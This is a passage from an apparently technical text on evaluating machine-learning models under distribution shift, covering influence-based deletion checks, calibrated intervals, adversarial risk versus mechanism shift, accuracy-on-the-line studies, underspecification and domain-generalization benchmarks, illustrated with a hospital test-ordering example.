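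Trying every subset is impractical, because testing the removal of every set of four records from a dataset of 400 would take over a billion analyses. Broderick and colleagues instead calculate an influence score for each record, which approximates how much the estimate would change if that record counted for slightly less. Starting with the records whose removal would most weaken the conclusion, they add up the scores until the conclusion should reverse, then delete those records and rerun the analysis once to check.

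One of their cases is a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply, and researchers surveyed more than 20,000 people a year later. Among people who took up the insurance because of the lottery, the insurance raised the share who described their health as better than poor by 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8, which is a very secure result by the usual standard. Deleting 155 chosen people, 0.66% of the sample, made the estimate slightly negative. Deleting 219 turned it into a statistically significant decrease of 3.0 points. For another of the study's health measures, deleting ten people removed statistical significance.

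A larger sample does not cure this. Let Δ be the distance the estimate must move to reverse the conclusion, and σ the standard error multiplied by √n. Sampling variation casts doubt on the conclusion when

Δ/σ ≤ 1.96/√n

whereas deleting a fraction of the records can reverse it when

Δ/σ ≤ T

Here T depends mainly on the fraction deleted and does not go to zero as n grows. If the influence scores follow a bell curve, T is about 0.027 for a 1% deletion. In that case, with more than roughly 5,400 records, deleting a chosen 1% can move an estimate further than its 95% margin of error, even when the statistical model is correct and the data contain no errors or outliers.

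Deleting the records that most affect a result is a severe test, since losing a random 1% would hardly matter. Some of the results Broderick and colleagues examined survived even when 5% or 10% of the records were chosen for deletion in this way. They advise researchers to keep the sensitive results but treat them as less applicable to somewhat different populations.

The rule's accuracy passes this test easily. Deleting 100 of the 10,000 test patients can lower it by at most 0.27 percentage points, and lowering it to 50% would require deleting 4,600 patients whom the rule classified correctly. Universal testing lowers accuracy to 50% without removing any patients, by changing only the test-order entry for the half who would otherwise have gone untested.

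Broderick and colleagues present their check as one tool within the wider practice of stability analysis, citing the statistician Bin Yu's 2013 paper *Stability*. This practice also covers the analyst's decisions, such as how to clean the data and which variables to include. A finding that survives many reasonable choices is more credible than one that depends on a single choice. But analyses of the same dataset may all share a bias.

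### Adding a distributional part to the error

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, try to include some of that shared bias in the margin of error. Let θ be the quantity of interest, such as accuracy, P the source and Q the target. The error of an estimate then has two parts:

estimate − θ(Q) = [estimate − θ(P)] + [θ(P) − θ(Q)]

The first bracketed term is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second is distributional error, which stays the same no matter how many records are drawn from P.

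To give the second part a size, Jeong and Rothenhäusler treat the source as a random distortion of the target. They divide the possible cases into many small cells, all equally likely under Q, multiply the probability of each cell by a random positive weight, and rescale so that the total is 1. The weights stand for many small accidents in how people collected the data. The average of any measurement ψ over n records then has variance

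(δ²/n) × Var_Q(ψ), with δ² = 1 + nδ²_dist − δ²_dist

where δ²_dist is the strength of the distortion. If it is zero, δ² is 1 and the usual formula returns.

Suppose accuracy is around 73%, the distributional part of its error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and both parts of the error follow a bell curve. The results are then as follows.

| Test patients | Sampling part (points) | Total (points) | δ² | How often the usual 95% interval contains the target accuracy |
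|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.40 | 2.44 | 3.0 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 2.05 | 21 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 204 | 11% |

Using a hundred times as many patients reduces the total from about 2.4 points to 2.0, but the usual interval becomes much narrower and so misses the target accuracy more often. No amount of source data makes the estimate more precise than one from about 490 patients drawn directly from the target.

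δ² is hard to estimate because, as Jeong and Rothenhäusler note, even unlimited data from one distorted source look exactly like data from an undistorted one. They therefore estimate the same quantity in several ways that should agree at the target, for instance with regressions that adjust for different background variables. If the estimates disagree by more than sampling error can explain, the excess indicates how strong the distortion is, and they widen the interval to match.

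In simulations with eight such regressions, the widened intervals contained the true value much more often than ordinary ones, but the simulated distortions followed the random model the method assumes. Jeong and Rothenhäusler also ranked seven possible influences on the grades of 649 Portuguese students, using random halves of the data. When they combined ten regressions, both halves gave the same strongest influence in 21% of 500 trials, compared with 10% with one regression picked at random. Both halves came from the same two schools, so this is an improvement in stability under resampling.

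The method relies on a symmetry assumption: if two events are equally likely, the distortion must make their probabilities equally variable. At the hospital, half the patients are sick and half get the test, so both shares should vary by similar amounts. But a policy of universal testing raises the share tested from 50% to 100% and leaves the share who are sick at 50%. In their later work, Jeong and Rothenhäusler call such a shift sparse, because it affects only part of the system. The calibrated intervals are for dense shifts, made up of many small random changes. Even for dense shifts, *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) describes the intervals as "valid on average" over many possible distortions as well as many samples, which does not guarantee that they are valid for one particular hospital. Jeong and Rothenhäusler reply that their assumption, though strong, is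 weaker than the common assumption that source and target are identical, which is the special case δ²_dist = 0.

Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, allow for both a systematic and a random change. They correct the systematic part by importance weighting, which means reweighting the source data to resemble the target in some observed characteristics, and treat the remainder as random. When the whole change is random, the difference between a source average and a target average has variance

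(1/n_s + 1/n_t + δ²_dist) × Var_P(ψ)

where n_s and n_t are the two sample sizes. The same δ²_dist applies to every variable, so a hospital can estimate it from patients' characteristics before it knows any outcomes. It can also check whether different characteristics give similar answers. Under universal testing they would not: the patients' ages would indicate no distortion at all, and the test orders an enormous one.

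Importance weighting on the test order would not fix the estimate either, because it corrects only for covariate shift, and the rule's accuracy stays at 73% under that kind of shift.

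## What adversarial tests can and cannot show

A vendor may also attack its own model by making small changes to the test inputs, choosing the most harmful ones it can find, and reporting how often the model still gives the right answer. This test and a test for mechanism shift allow different changes, so a model can do well on either one and badly on the other. The adversarial test is therefore not a stricter version of the test for mechanism shift, even though the vendor looks for the worst case.

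### Adversarial risk

An attack of this kind estimates the model's adversarial risk. Several definitions exist, which Pydi and Jog (2022) compare in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. The most common is

R_ε(f) = E_P[ max over x′ with d(X, x′) ≤ ε of loss(Y, f(x′)) ]

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the attacker's budget. For each case drawn from the source distribution P, the attacker may replace the input X with any x′ within distance ε of it. When ε is zero, the adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk.

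Adversarial risk is the average of the maximum loss in each case, where the attacker makes a new choice for every case, knowing the true outcome. Worst-case risk over a set U of distributions is the maximum of the average loss, so the tester chooses one distribution for all cases. If U contains only changes to a single mechanism, the same new policy or new machine applies to every patient.

The budget ε limits how far each input can move, but a new policy can change an entry completely, such as from "not tested" to "tested", or bring in a different mix of patients.

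Adversarial risk also assumes that the true outcome Y stays the same when the input changes. That is reasonable for a lab value, since altering the recorded number does not change the patient's condition. It is less reasonable for images when the attacker's budget is large enough to turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Pydi and Jog note that under this definition even the best possible classifier can have a positive adversarial risk. The risk can be zero only if the inputs of the two classes lie at least 2ε apart. A mechanism shift does not require Y to stay the same, because it may be a conditional shift.

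Testers cannot try every x′, so they search for one that makes the model fail. A standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the loss and pulls it back whenever the change exceeds the budget. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but an attack may also fail just because the search was poor. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker. Pydi and Jog (2019) observe in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* that other researchers often break published defences later.

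### Two rules with opposite weaknesses

The hospital's "sick if tested" rule ignores lab values, so changing them doesn't affect its predictions. A second rule applies only to tested patients and predicts "sick" when the lab value is above 0. Suppose the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 for the sick and −0.5 for the healthy. Suppose also that clinicians' decisions about whom to test depend on whether patients are sick, but not on how high their values would be.

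A sick patient's value is then above 0 with 69% probability, and a healthy patient's is below 0 with the same probability, so the rule is 69% accurate whatever proportion of the tested patients are sick. But an attacker who can move each value by 0.5 will lower the values of the sick and raise those of the healthy. Both groups are then centred on 0, and the rule is right half the time.

| Rule | Accuracy under the old policy | After an attack of up to 0.5 on lab values | After the hospital starts testing everyone |
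|---|---|---|---|
| Sick if tested | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Sick if the lab value is above 0 (tested patients only) | 69% | 50% | 69% |

A hospital that chose between these rules by their accuracy under attack would pick the first, which would be the worse choice once the policy changed.

The attack also overstates the harm that an ordinary fault of the same size would do. Suppose the hospital tests everyone, and a badly calibrated machine adds 0.5 to every value. The rule now identifies 84% of the sick and 50% of the healthy correctly, so its accuracy falls from 69% to 67%. The attack lowers accuracy by 19 points rather than two because it shifts the values of the sick and the healthy in opposite directions, which requires knowing who is sick.

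### The link through optimal transport

Adversarial risk is nevertheless equal to the worst-case risk over a certain set of distributions. The set comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that treats a distribution as a pile of earth and studies the cheapest way to reshape it into another. The ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞, is the furthest that any of the earth has to travel under the plan that keeps this distance smallest. Let U_ε contain every distribution Q that has the same share of each outcome as P and satisfies

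W∞( P(X | Y = y), Q(X | Y = y) ) ≤ ε for every outcome y

Pydi and Jog prove that, under mild technical conditions, R_ε(f) equals the worst-case risk over U_ε. An attacker who moves each input by at most ε creates a new distribution of inputs for each outcome. This new distribution belongs to U_ε because the attack is a transport plan that moves nothing further than ε. Conversely, every distribution in U_ε has such a plan, which an attacker can follow case by case. Every attack therefore has the same risk as some distribution in U_ε, and vice versa.

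This result makes adversarial tests informative about some mechanism shifts. The calibration fault moves every value by 0.5 and doesn't change the outcomes, so it belongs to U_0.5. The rule is 50% accurate under a perfect attack, so it must be at least 50% accurate under that fault, though this is a very conservative bound.

An adversarial test can fail to show a model's accuracy under a new testing policy, whatever the attacker's budget. Suppose test orders are coded as 1 for tested patients and 0 for the rest. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change any order, so the "sick if tested" rule keeps its 73% accuracy. With a budget of 1, the attacker can cancel the orders of sick patients and forge orders for healthy ones, which lowers the accuracy to zero. This budget also allows universal testing, but the rule's accuracy under universal testing is 50%, which the adversarial test does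 not report at any budget. The attacker also cannot produce label shifts, because the share of each outcome is fixed.

The choice of distance also matters. Other Wasserstein distances limit the average movement instead of the largest, and Pydi and Jog show that this makes the attacker at least as powerful for the same budget. The difference is large in the lab example, where an attacker who may move values by 0.5 on average can ignore patients the rule already misclassifies, and those whose values are far from 0, and use the whole budget on the rest. The rule's accuracy then falls to about 8%.

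Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence resemble adversarial attacks less, because they only change the weight of existing cases. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds close links between Wasserstein sets and adversarial training, but no strong theoretical connection for divergences of this type. Blanchet and colleagues' stability measure allows cases to be both moved and reweighted. It keeps the assumption about outcomes by giving any change of label an infinite cost.

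### A comparison of 204 image models

The theory leaves open whether models that resist attacks also tend to cope with real changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 213 test conditions and 204 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a widely used benchmark. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added blur, simulated fog or adversarial perturbations. Others used unmodified photographs from new sources, including ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating the process used to collect the original test set.

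More accurate models usually do better on every test set, which could make robustness measures appear related when they are not. Taori and colleagues therefore used 78 ordinary models to estimate β, the accuracy to expect on the new photographs given a model's accuracy on the standard ones. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on the standard set)

Among the remaining models, which had special robustness training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and robustness to synthetic changes was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. A model's resistance to attack was therefore almost useless for predicting how it would handle the new photographs.

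Resistance to attacks did help with some natural changes. In one test, models had to classify the hardest of about 20 neighbouring video frames. The frames look nearly the same to people, so the differences between them resemble small perturbations. Adversarially trained models, which are trained partly on attacked images, beat their expected accuracy by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that, for one common architecture, they still did worse than models without it, by 8.5 and 0.7 points. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained model beat its expected accuracy by 22.7 points and its counterpart without adversarial training by 5.7.

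These results describe the image models of 2020. A later benchmark of 55 models, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), reports a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture.

### Why adversarial training can help or harm

One explanation for the trade-off comes from Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They distinguish core features, which determine the outcome, from spurious ones, which merely accompany it in the training data. For a linear model with weights θ, the best attack increases the size of each error by

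ε × ‖θ‖_q

where the norm ‖·‖_q depends on how the budget works. Suppose a core feature and a spurious one have the same scale and nearly always agree. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each. If the budget limits the overall length of the change (an ℓ₂ attack), the extra error is ε in the first case and 0.71ε in the second, so training favours the model that uses both. If the budget limits the change to each feature separately (an ℓ∞ attack), the extra error is ε in both cases and the advantage disappears. It returns if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones, because the same budget then disturbs them less.

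Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained image models on images that differed from the training data in other ways. Under corruptions such as noise and blur, accuracy fell about as much as the models' lower standard accuracy would predict. It fell further than predicted on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs people took of household objects at home, from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. The researchers also measured how much accuracy each model lost when an object appeared on a random background instead of one typical of its class. Nine of the ten models trained against ℓ₂ attacks lost more than their normally trained counterparts, as did five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

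The hospital could run into the same problem. Training a model against altered lab values would make it rely more on whether a test was ordered, since the attacker cannot change that, and so more on the hospital's policy for ordering tests.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that perturbations can help rather than harm. In their analysis, ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature when its correlation with the outcome is moderate. When the correlation is extreme, they still help if the core feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious one. The experiments use only simulated data that match the theory, so they show that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs.

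### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence that adversarial training helps comes from birdsong, where the shift was real. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained two models mostly on clear recordings of individual birds and tested them on continuous recordings from seven field datasets, with background noise and overlapping calls. The better of two kinds of adversarial training raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.41 for one model and from 0.38 to 0.42 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the dataset where it helped most, the second model's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32, but on two others it did not change.

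The improved models were still easy to attack. Perturbations half the size of those used in training reduced every model's score to below 0.01, where 1 means the attack had no effect. Better performance in the field evidently did not require much resistance to attack.

Results for medical images are encouraging but less direct. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarial training on five datasets. Adversarial training helped with artificially corrupted images on four of them. On one of those four, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 27.7% to 60.9% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.9% to 72.6%. Mouton and colleagues did not test natural shifts, such as images from an independent source. Taori and colleagues' correlation of 0.24 is a reason not to assume that the gain would carry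 over to such shifts.

Studies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, show that a model can be robust to distribution shifts but not to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) describes the original CLIP as strongly robust to distribution shifts. Its accuracy across ten datasets was 63.7%, but it fell to 0.0% under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps. One form of adversarial fine-tuning (further training on attacked images) raised accuracy under attack to 11.4% but cut accuracy on clean images to 32.8%.

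Fine-tuning of this kind can also make a model worse on unusual real images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 vision-language models. The adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP did worse than standard CLIP in most cases, including on difficult natural photographs and on objects bearing misleading words. The collectors of the photographs had kept only images that an earlier model got wrong, so the sample was not typical. The ranking of adversarially fine-tuned models can also change with the data. *AGFT* (2026) reports that its own method did worse than a rival on ImageNet but better on two shifted versions of it.

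Since 2020, researchers have found a real shift under which adversarial training helps, and have partly explained when it should. The results for CLIP show that the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) is too general when it presents adversarial training as a robust technique for improving performance on shifted data. A developer who expects noisier recordings has good reason to try adversarial training, but needs data from the expected shift to find out whether it worked.

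### When somebody chooses the inputs

Adversarial tests are valuable in their own right when people have a reason to deceive the model. Taori and colleagues call adversarial examples "a genuine security problem" and say their findings are not a reason to stop studying them. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to security because it weights each error by how often it occurs naturally, whereas an attacker who finds an error that affects one case in a million can cause it every time.

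The attacker can be someone who supplies the data. Suppose an insurer pays a clinic more for each patient whom the lab-value rule labels sick. The clinic can raise the share of healthy patients labelled sick from 31% to 50% by adding 0.5 to their recorded values. An adversarial test on lab values would reveal this weakness, but a test for changes in ordering policy would not.

The test still has to cover what the attacker can do. Jia and colleagues used photographs of objects bearing printed or handwritten labels with the wrong names. These labels are effective against CLIP, but a test limited to small pixel changes would miss them. If the insurer relied on the "sick if tested" rule instead, the clinic could order tests for healthy patients without changing any lab values.

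## Whether held-out accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

On many image benchmarks, the model with the best held-out accuracy is also the most accurate after the shift. If this were always true, testing would be much easier, because shifted data are often hard to get. But at the hospital, "sick if tested" is more accurate than the lab-value rule among tested patients under the old ordering policy (73% to 69%) and less accurate once the hospital tests everyone (50% to 69%).

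### A straight line across thousands of models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each shift, they scored the models on one test set from the source distribution and one from the target distribution, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy.

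Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale could fit only over a limited range.

On the probit scale, the points often fell almost exactly on a line. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for.

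| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

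On CIFAR-10, training for longer, using more source data or changing the model's size moved models along the line and not off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Suppose there are two equally common classes, the inputs follow bell curves centred on μ and −μ with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the model is a linear classifier with weights θ. Its source accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the centres by β in a random direction Δ. On the probit scale,

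target accuracy = (α/γ) × source accuracy + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ. The last term is therefore close to zero, and every linear classifier lies near the same line, with slope α/γ.

The theory also suggests that the line should fail if Δ depends on the models. A new ordering policy creates that dependence because it changes exactly the signal that "sick if tested" relies on. The line should also fail if the noise changes shape. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images.

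The clearest exception in their data comes from models that looked for breast cancer in tissue images. The target images came from a hospital that was absent from the training data and had its own staining and imaging methods. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

### Ranking and level

Even if models' source and target accuracies fall exactly on a line, source accuracy alone predicts only how the models rank on the target. In one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, the line has a slope of 0.7 on probit-scaled axes. A model that is 95% accurate on the source is then 87.5% accurate on the target, and one that is 90% accurate on the source falls to 81.5%. The first model is still better, but its error rate has risen from 5% to 12.5%. A hospital that needs at least 68% accuracy has to know how accurate the model is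 on the target, and it cannot work out the slope of the line without labelled target data.

The line is also the baseline for effective robustness, Taori and colleagues' measure of how far a model's target accuracy lies above what its source accuracy predicts. The measure distinguishes training methods that help specifically with the shift from those that just produce better models. But it should not be used to choose which model to use. Replacing one in nine predictions of the model with accuracies of 95% and 87.5% with a coin toss would lower its accuracies to 90% and about 83.4%. The model would then be nearly two points above the line, despite being worse on both distributions.

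### Equal scores and unequal failures

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Some of these models may perform well under a shift and others badly, and the procedure has no way to select the good ones.

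One of their experiments concerned acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The models used electronic health records to estimate, every six hours, a patient's risk of kidney injury in the next 48 hours. The records covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers used three types of recurrent neural network, which process a record step by step, and trained each type with five random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights, and there is normally no reason to prefer one seed to another. On held-out data, the 15 models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a measure that is higher when a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms.

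The stress tests altered features of the records that depend partly on hospital routine. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients have a creatinine test in the morning, as part of a broad panel, but those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other times, often with a smaller panel. The timing and choice of panel therefore give some indication of how worried the clinicians are. The researchers first shifted all of a patient's data by a fixed number of hours, then also deleted the blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury.

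Scores fell and spread further apart, especially after both changes. The researchers compared two networks of the same type that differed only in their seeds. The risk estimates of one changed far more than those of the other, and most of the decisions that flipped in one network were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other. Some loss was to be expected, since kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests carry real medical information, but that doesn't explain why models with nearly equal held-out scores were affected so differently. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out data, so relying on the time of day had brought no benefit.

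These results do not contradict the straight lines, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose source accuracies differed widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose source accuracies were nearly equal. In another of their experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image model with different seeds. Mean accuracy was 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Held-out accuracy was at best weakly related to accuracy on the corrupted images, so choosing the copy with the highest held-out score would have been little better than choosing at random. On ObjectNet's photographs of household objects, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, so how much the choice of seed matters depends on the shift.

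D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the results of a stress test apply only to the trained model that was tested, not to its architecture or training method. A vendor who retrains a model with a new seed should therefore test it again.

### How noisy labels can reverse the line

Higher source accuracy can also go with lower target accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this reversal by combining wrong labels in the training data, models that fit every training label including the wrong ones (interpolation), and a spurious feature.

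Their larger experiment used satellite images in 30 classes, sampled so that the region of the world was a clue to the class. They corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted all the noisy labels, source and target accuracy were inversely related. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and the models stopped short of fitting them all. In a second experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that the colour was a clue to the label. The relation was positive at low levels of label noise and negative at high levels.

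A model cannot learn a wrong label from the features that determine the right one, so it memorizes the example by putting weight on irrelevant features. This may cost little on the source, but a shift can move many of those features at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a bound for linear classifiers. Suppose a model uses m irrelevant features, each with a weight between τ and M in size. The shift moves these features independently, with a spread of at most σ, and on average pushes against the weights by at least γ. If no case in the positive class had a score above C before the shift, and C is at most mτγ, the shift makes the model misclassify each correctly classified positive case with probability at least

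1 − exp( −m(τγ − C/m)² / 2σ²M² )

With weights of 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, this is 34% for 30 irrelevant features, 71% for 40 and over 99.9% for 100. In their simulations, adding training data raised source accuracy with or without label noise, but it lowered target accuracy when the labels were noisy. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize, which gives the model more irrelevant features to depend on.

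A corruption probability of 0.5 is far higher than most developers would tolerate, but the experiment shows that the reversal can happen. The result for models that did not fit every label suggests stopping training early as a precaution.

### Choosing a model without target data

Researchers have proposed many training methods for domain generalization, the task of learning from several environments and performing well in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a testbed, DomainBed, to compare eight of them with ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training data. Some earlier papers had not explained how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data to choose them. In DomainBed, every method got 20 random tries at finding good settings and the same rules for choosing among them. The study involved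 training 45,900 neural networks.

The table gives average accuracy over seven image datasets and, separately, the results on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits where the link between colour and label differs between environments. IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training environment.

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training, average | Best specialized method, average | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
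|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one training environment at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-out data from the target | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say this does not refute the earlier work, because their ordinary training used a larger network and more varied images than many earlier comparisons.

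The Colored MNIST columns show why choosing the settings is part of the problem of domain generalization. IRM beat ordinary training by almost 12 points, but only when the researchers used target data to choose the settings. The 20 tries included good settings, but held-out data from the training environments did not identify them. Choosing by source accuracy assumes that the target resembles the source, and a domain generalization method is supposed to work without that assumption.

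Leaving out one environment at a time did worse here, even though it seems to better mimic testing in a new environment. Colored MNIST accounted for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ordinary training lost. Leaving one out assumes that the new environment comes from the same population of environments as the old ones, and a few training environments may represent that population poorly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also concludes that, without further assumptions, source data are unreliable for choosing a model for shifted data. It adds that even a good result on shifted data may be accidental if the problem is underspecified.

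It is harder to know whether a test environment is new to today's models. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed's protocol for not dealing explicitly with pretrained weights, which may carry information about the test environment. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that training sets collected from the web cover so many styles of image that they may already include the style that is supposed to be unseen.

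### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

A developer might instead pick the training method that does best on a public benchmark for spurious correlations, but which method does best depends on the benchmark. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published results for 22 methods, scored by accuracy on the group where each did worst. The best method on Waterbirds, which places birds on misleading backgrounds, was the second-worst on NICO++, which shows objects in varied contexts. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

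Bell and colleagues argue that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar problems should rank methods similarly. To measure similarity, they train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare how well each explains the outcomes in the worst group:

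K = log( likelihood under the reweighted model / likelihood under the ordinary model )

A high K means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the two benchmarks pose different problems. ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, met none of the three conditions.

They advise computing K for one's own dataset and trusting the benchmark with the closest value. This is more sensible than averaging over benchmarks, but it requires knowing which spurious feature to worry about and having it recorded for each case.

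### When the line comes from the benchmark or the average

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that would make a spurious feature harmful. If an image's background helps a model at the target as well as at the source, models that use it will do well on both, and a plot of target accuracy against source accuracy will show a rising line. On this view, the line reflects the choice of test sets and may be weak evidence of robustness.

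In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for harmful shifts inside existing test sets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target cases each model got right. They then used an optimization procedure to search for a group of cases on which models with higher source accuracy did worse.

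The group that made up the largest share of its test set consisted of chest X-rays. The models learned from four collections of X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the source collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86 when all its images were included, but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000 (77%).

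A model can have higher overall accuracy than another and still be less accurate on the group that includes most patients. In an invented example, 77 of 100 patients belong to the chosen group. Model A is correct for 58 of them and model B for 62. Among the other 23 patients, A is correct for 21 and B for 12. Overall, A is correct for 79 patients and B for 74.

A search over so many possible groups could produce a negative correlation by chance. The researchers therefore checked each group on models not used in the search. The correlation was still negative, though weaker when those models also had different architectures. The correlation stayed positive in random groups and was near zero in the cases that models most often got wrong, so the chosen cases are not simply the hardest ones. But the check used new models on the same images, so it does not show whether a similar group would be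 found among new patients.

The groups varied greatly in size. In PACS, a dataset of objects in different artistic styles, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the target images. The preprint says that the overall correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging, but the evidence better supports the weaker wording in the published abstract, which says that it "can be".

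It may also be hard to tell in advance who belongs to such a group. In the X-ray data, 68% of the chosen group had one category of disorders of the lung lining, compared with 61% overall. That difference is too small for a hospital to use to decide which patients need a different model.

### When held-out accuracy is usable evidence

Held-out accuracy is a reasonable basis for choosing between two models if the following conditions hold.

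1. The gap between the models is larger than the differences that random seeds produce. A developer can check this by training each model several times.
2. Similar models have followed a rising line under a similar shift. Miller and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect that a line found for one shift will also appear for similar ones, but a line for photographs is no evidence about tissue slides.
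3. The expected change does not affect a signal on which the higher-scoring model relies more heavily.
4. The models have not memorized wrong labels. If about 10% of the training labels are wrong and a model fits 100% of them, it has.
5. The ranking also holds within the groups of cases that matter to the user.

The choice between the hospital's two rules fails the third condition, and anyone who knows how the rules work can see this without new data. It is much harder to know which signals matter in a neural network, so the tester needs cases from the changed process. A modest number may be enough to correct a bad choice. With 100 labelled patients from a hospital that already tests everyone, the expected difference between the two rules is 19 points, nearly three times its standard error of 6.8.

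## Testing on data from other places and times

Cases produced by a changed process usually come from another hospital, region or year. External validation means testing a finished model on cases from settings that contributed nothing to its development. It is the most direct test of stability to mechanism shift because the changed data are real. But the tester does not control what changes. Two hospitals differ in much more than how they order tests, and they may also differ in how they later decide who was sick.

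### Setting up the test

The vendor of the "sick if tested" rule could check its claim about ordering policies in five steps.

1. Choose environments in which the named mechanism differs. The vendor needs hospitals with different ordering policies, and should measure s and h, the shares of sick and healthy patients tested, at each one. Ten hospitals that follow the same guideline provide no evidence about a change of policy.
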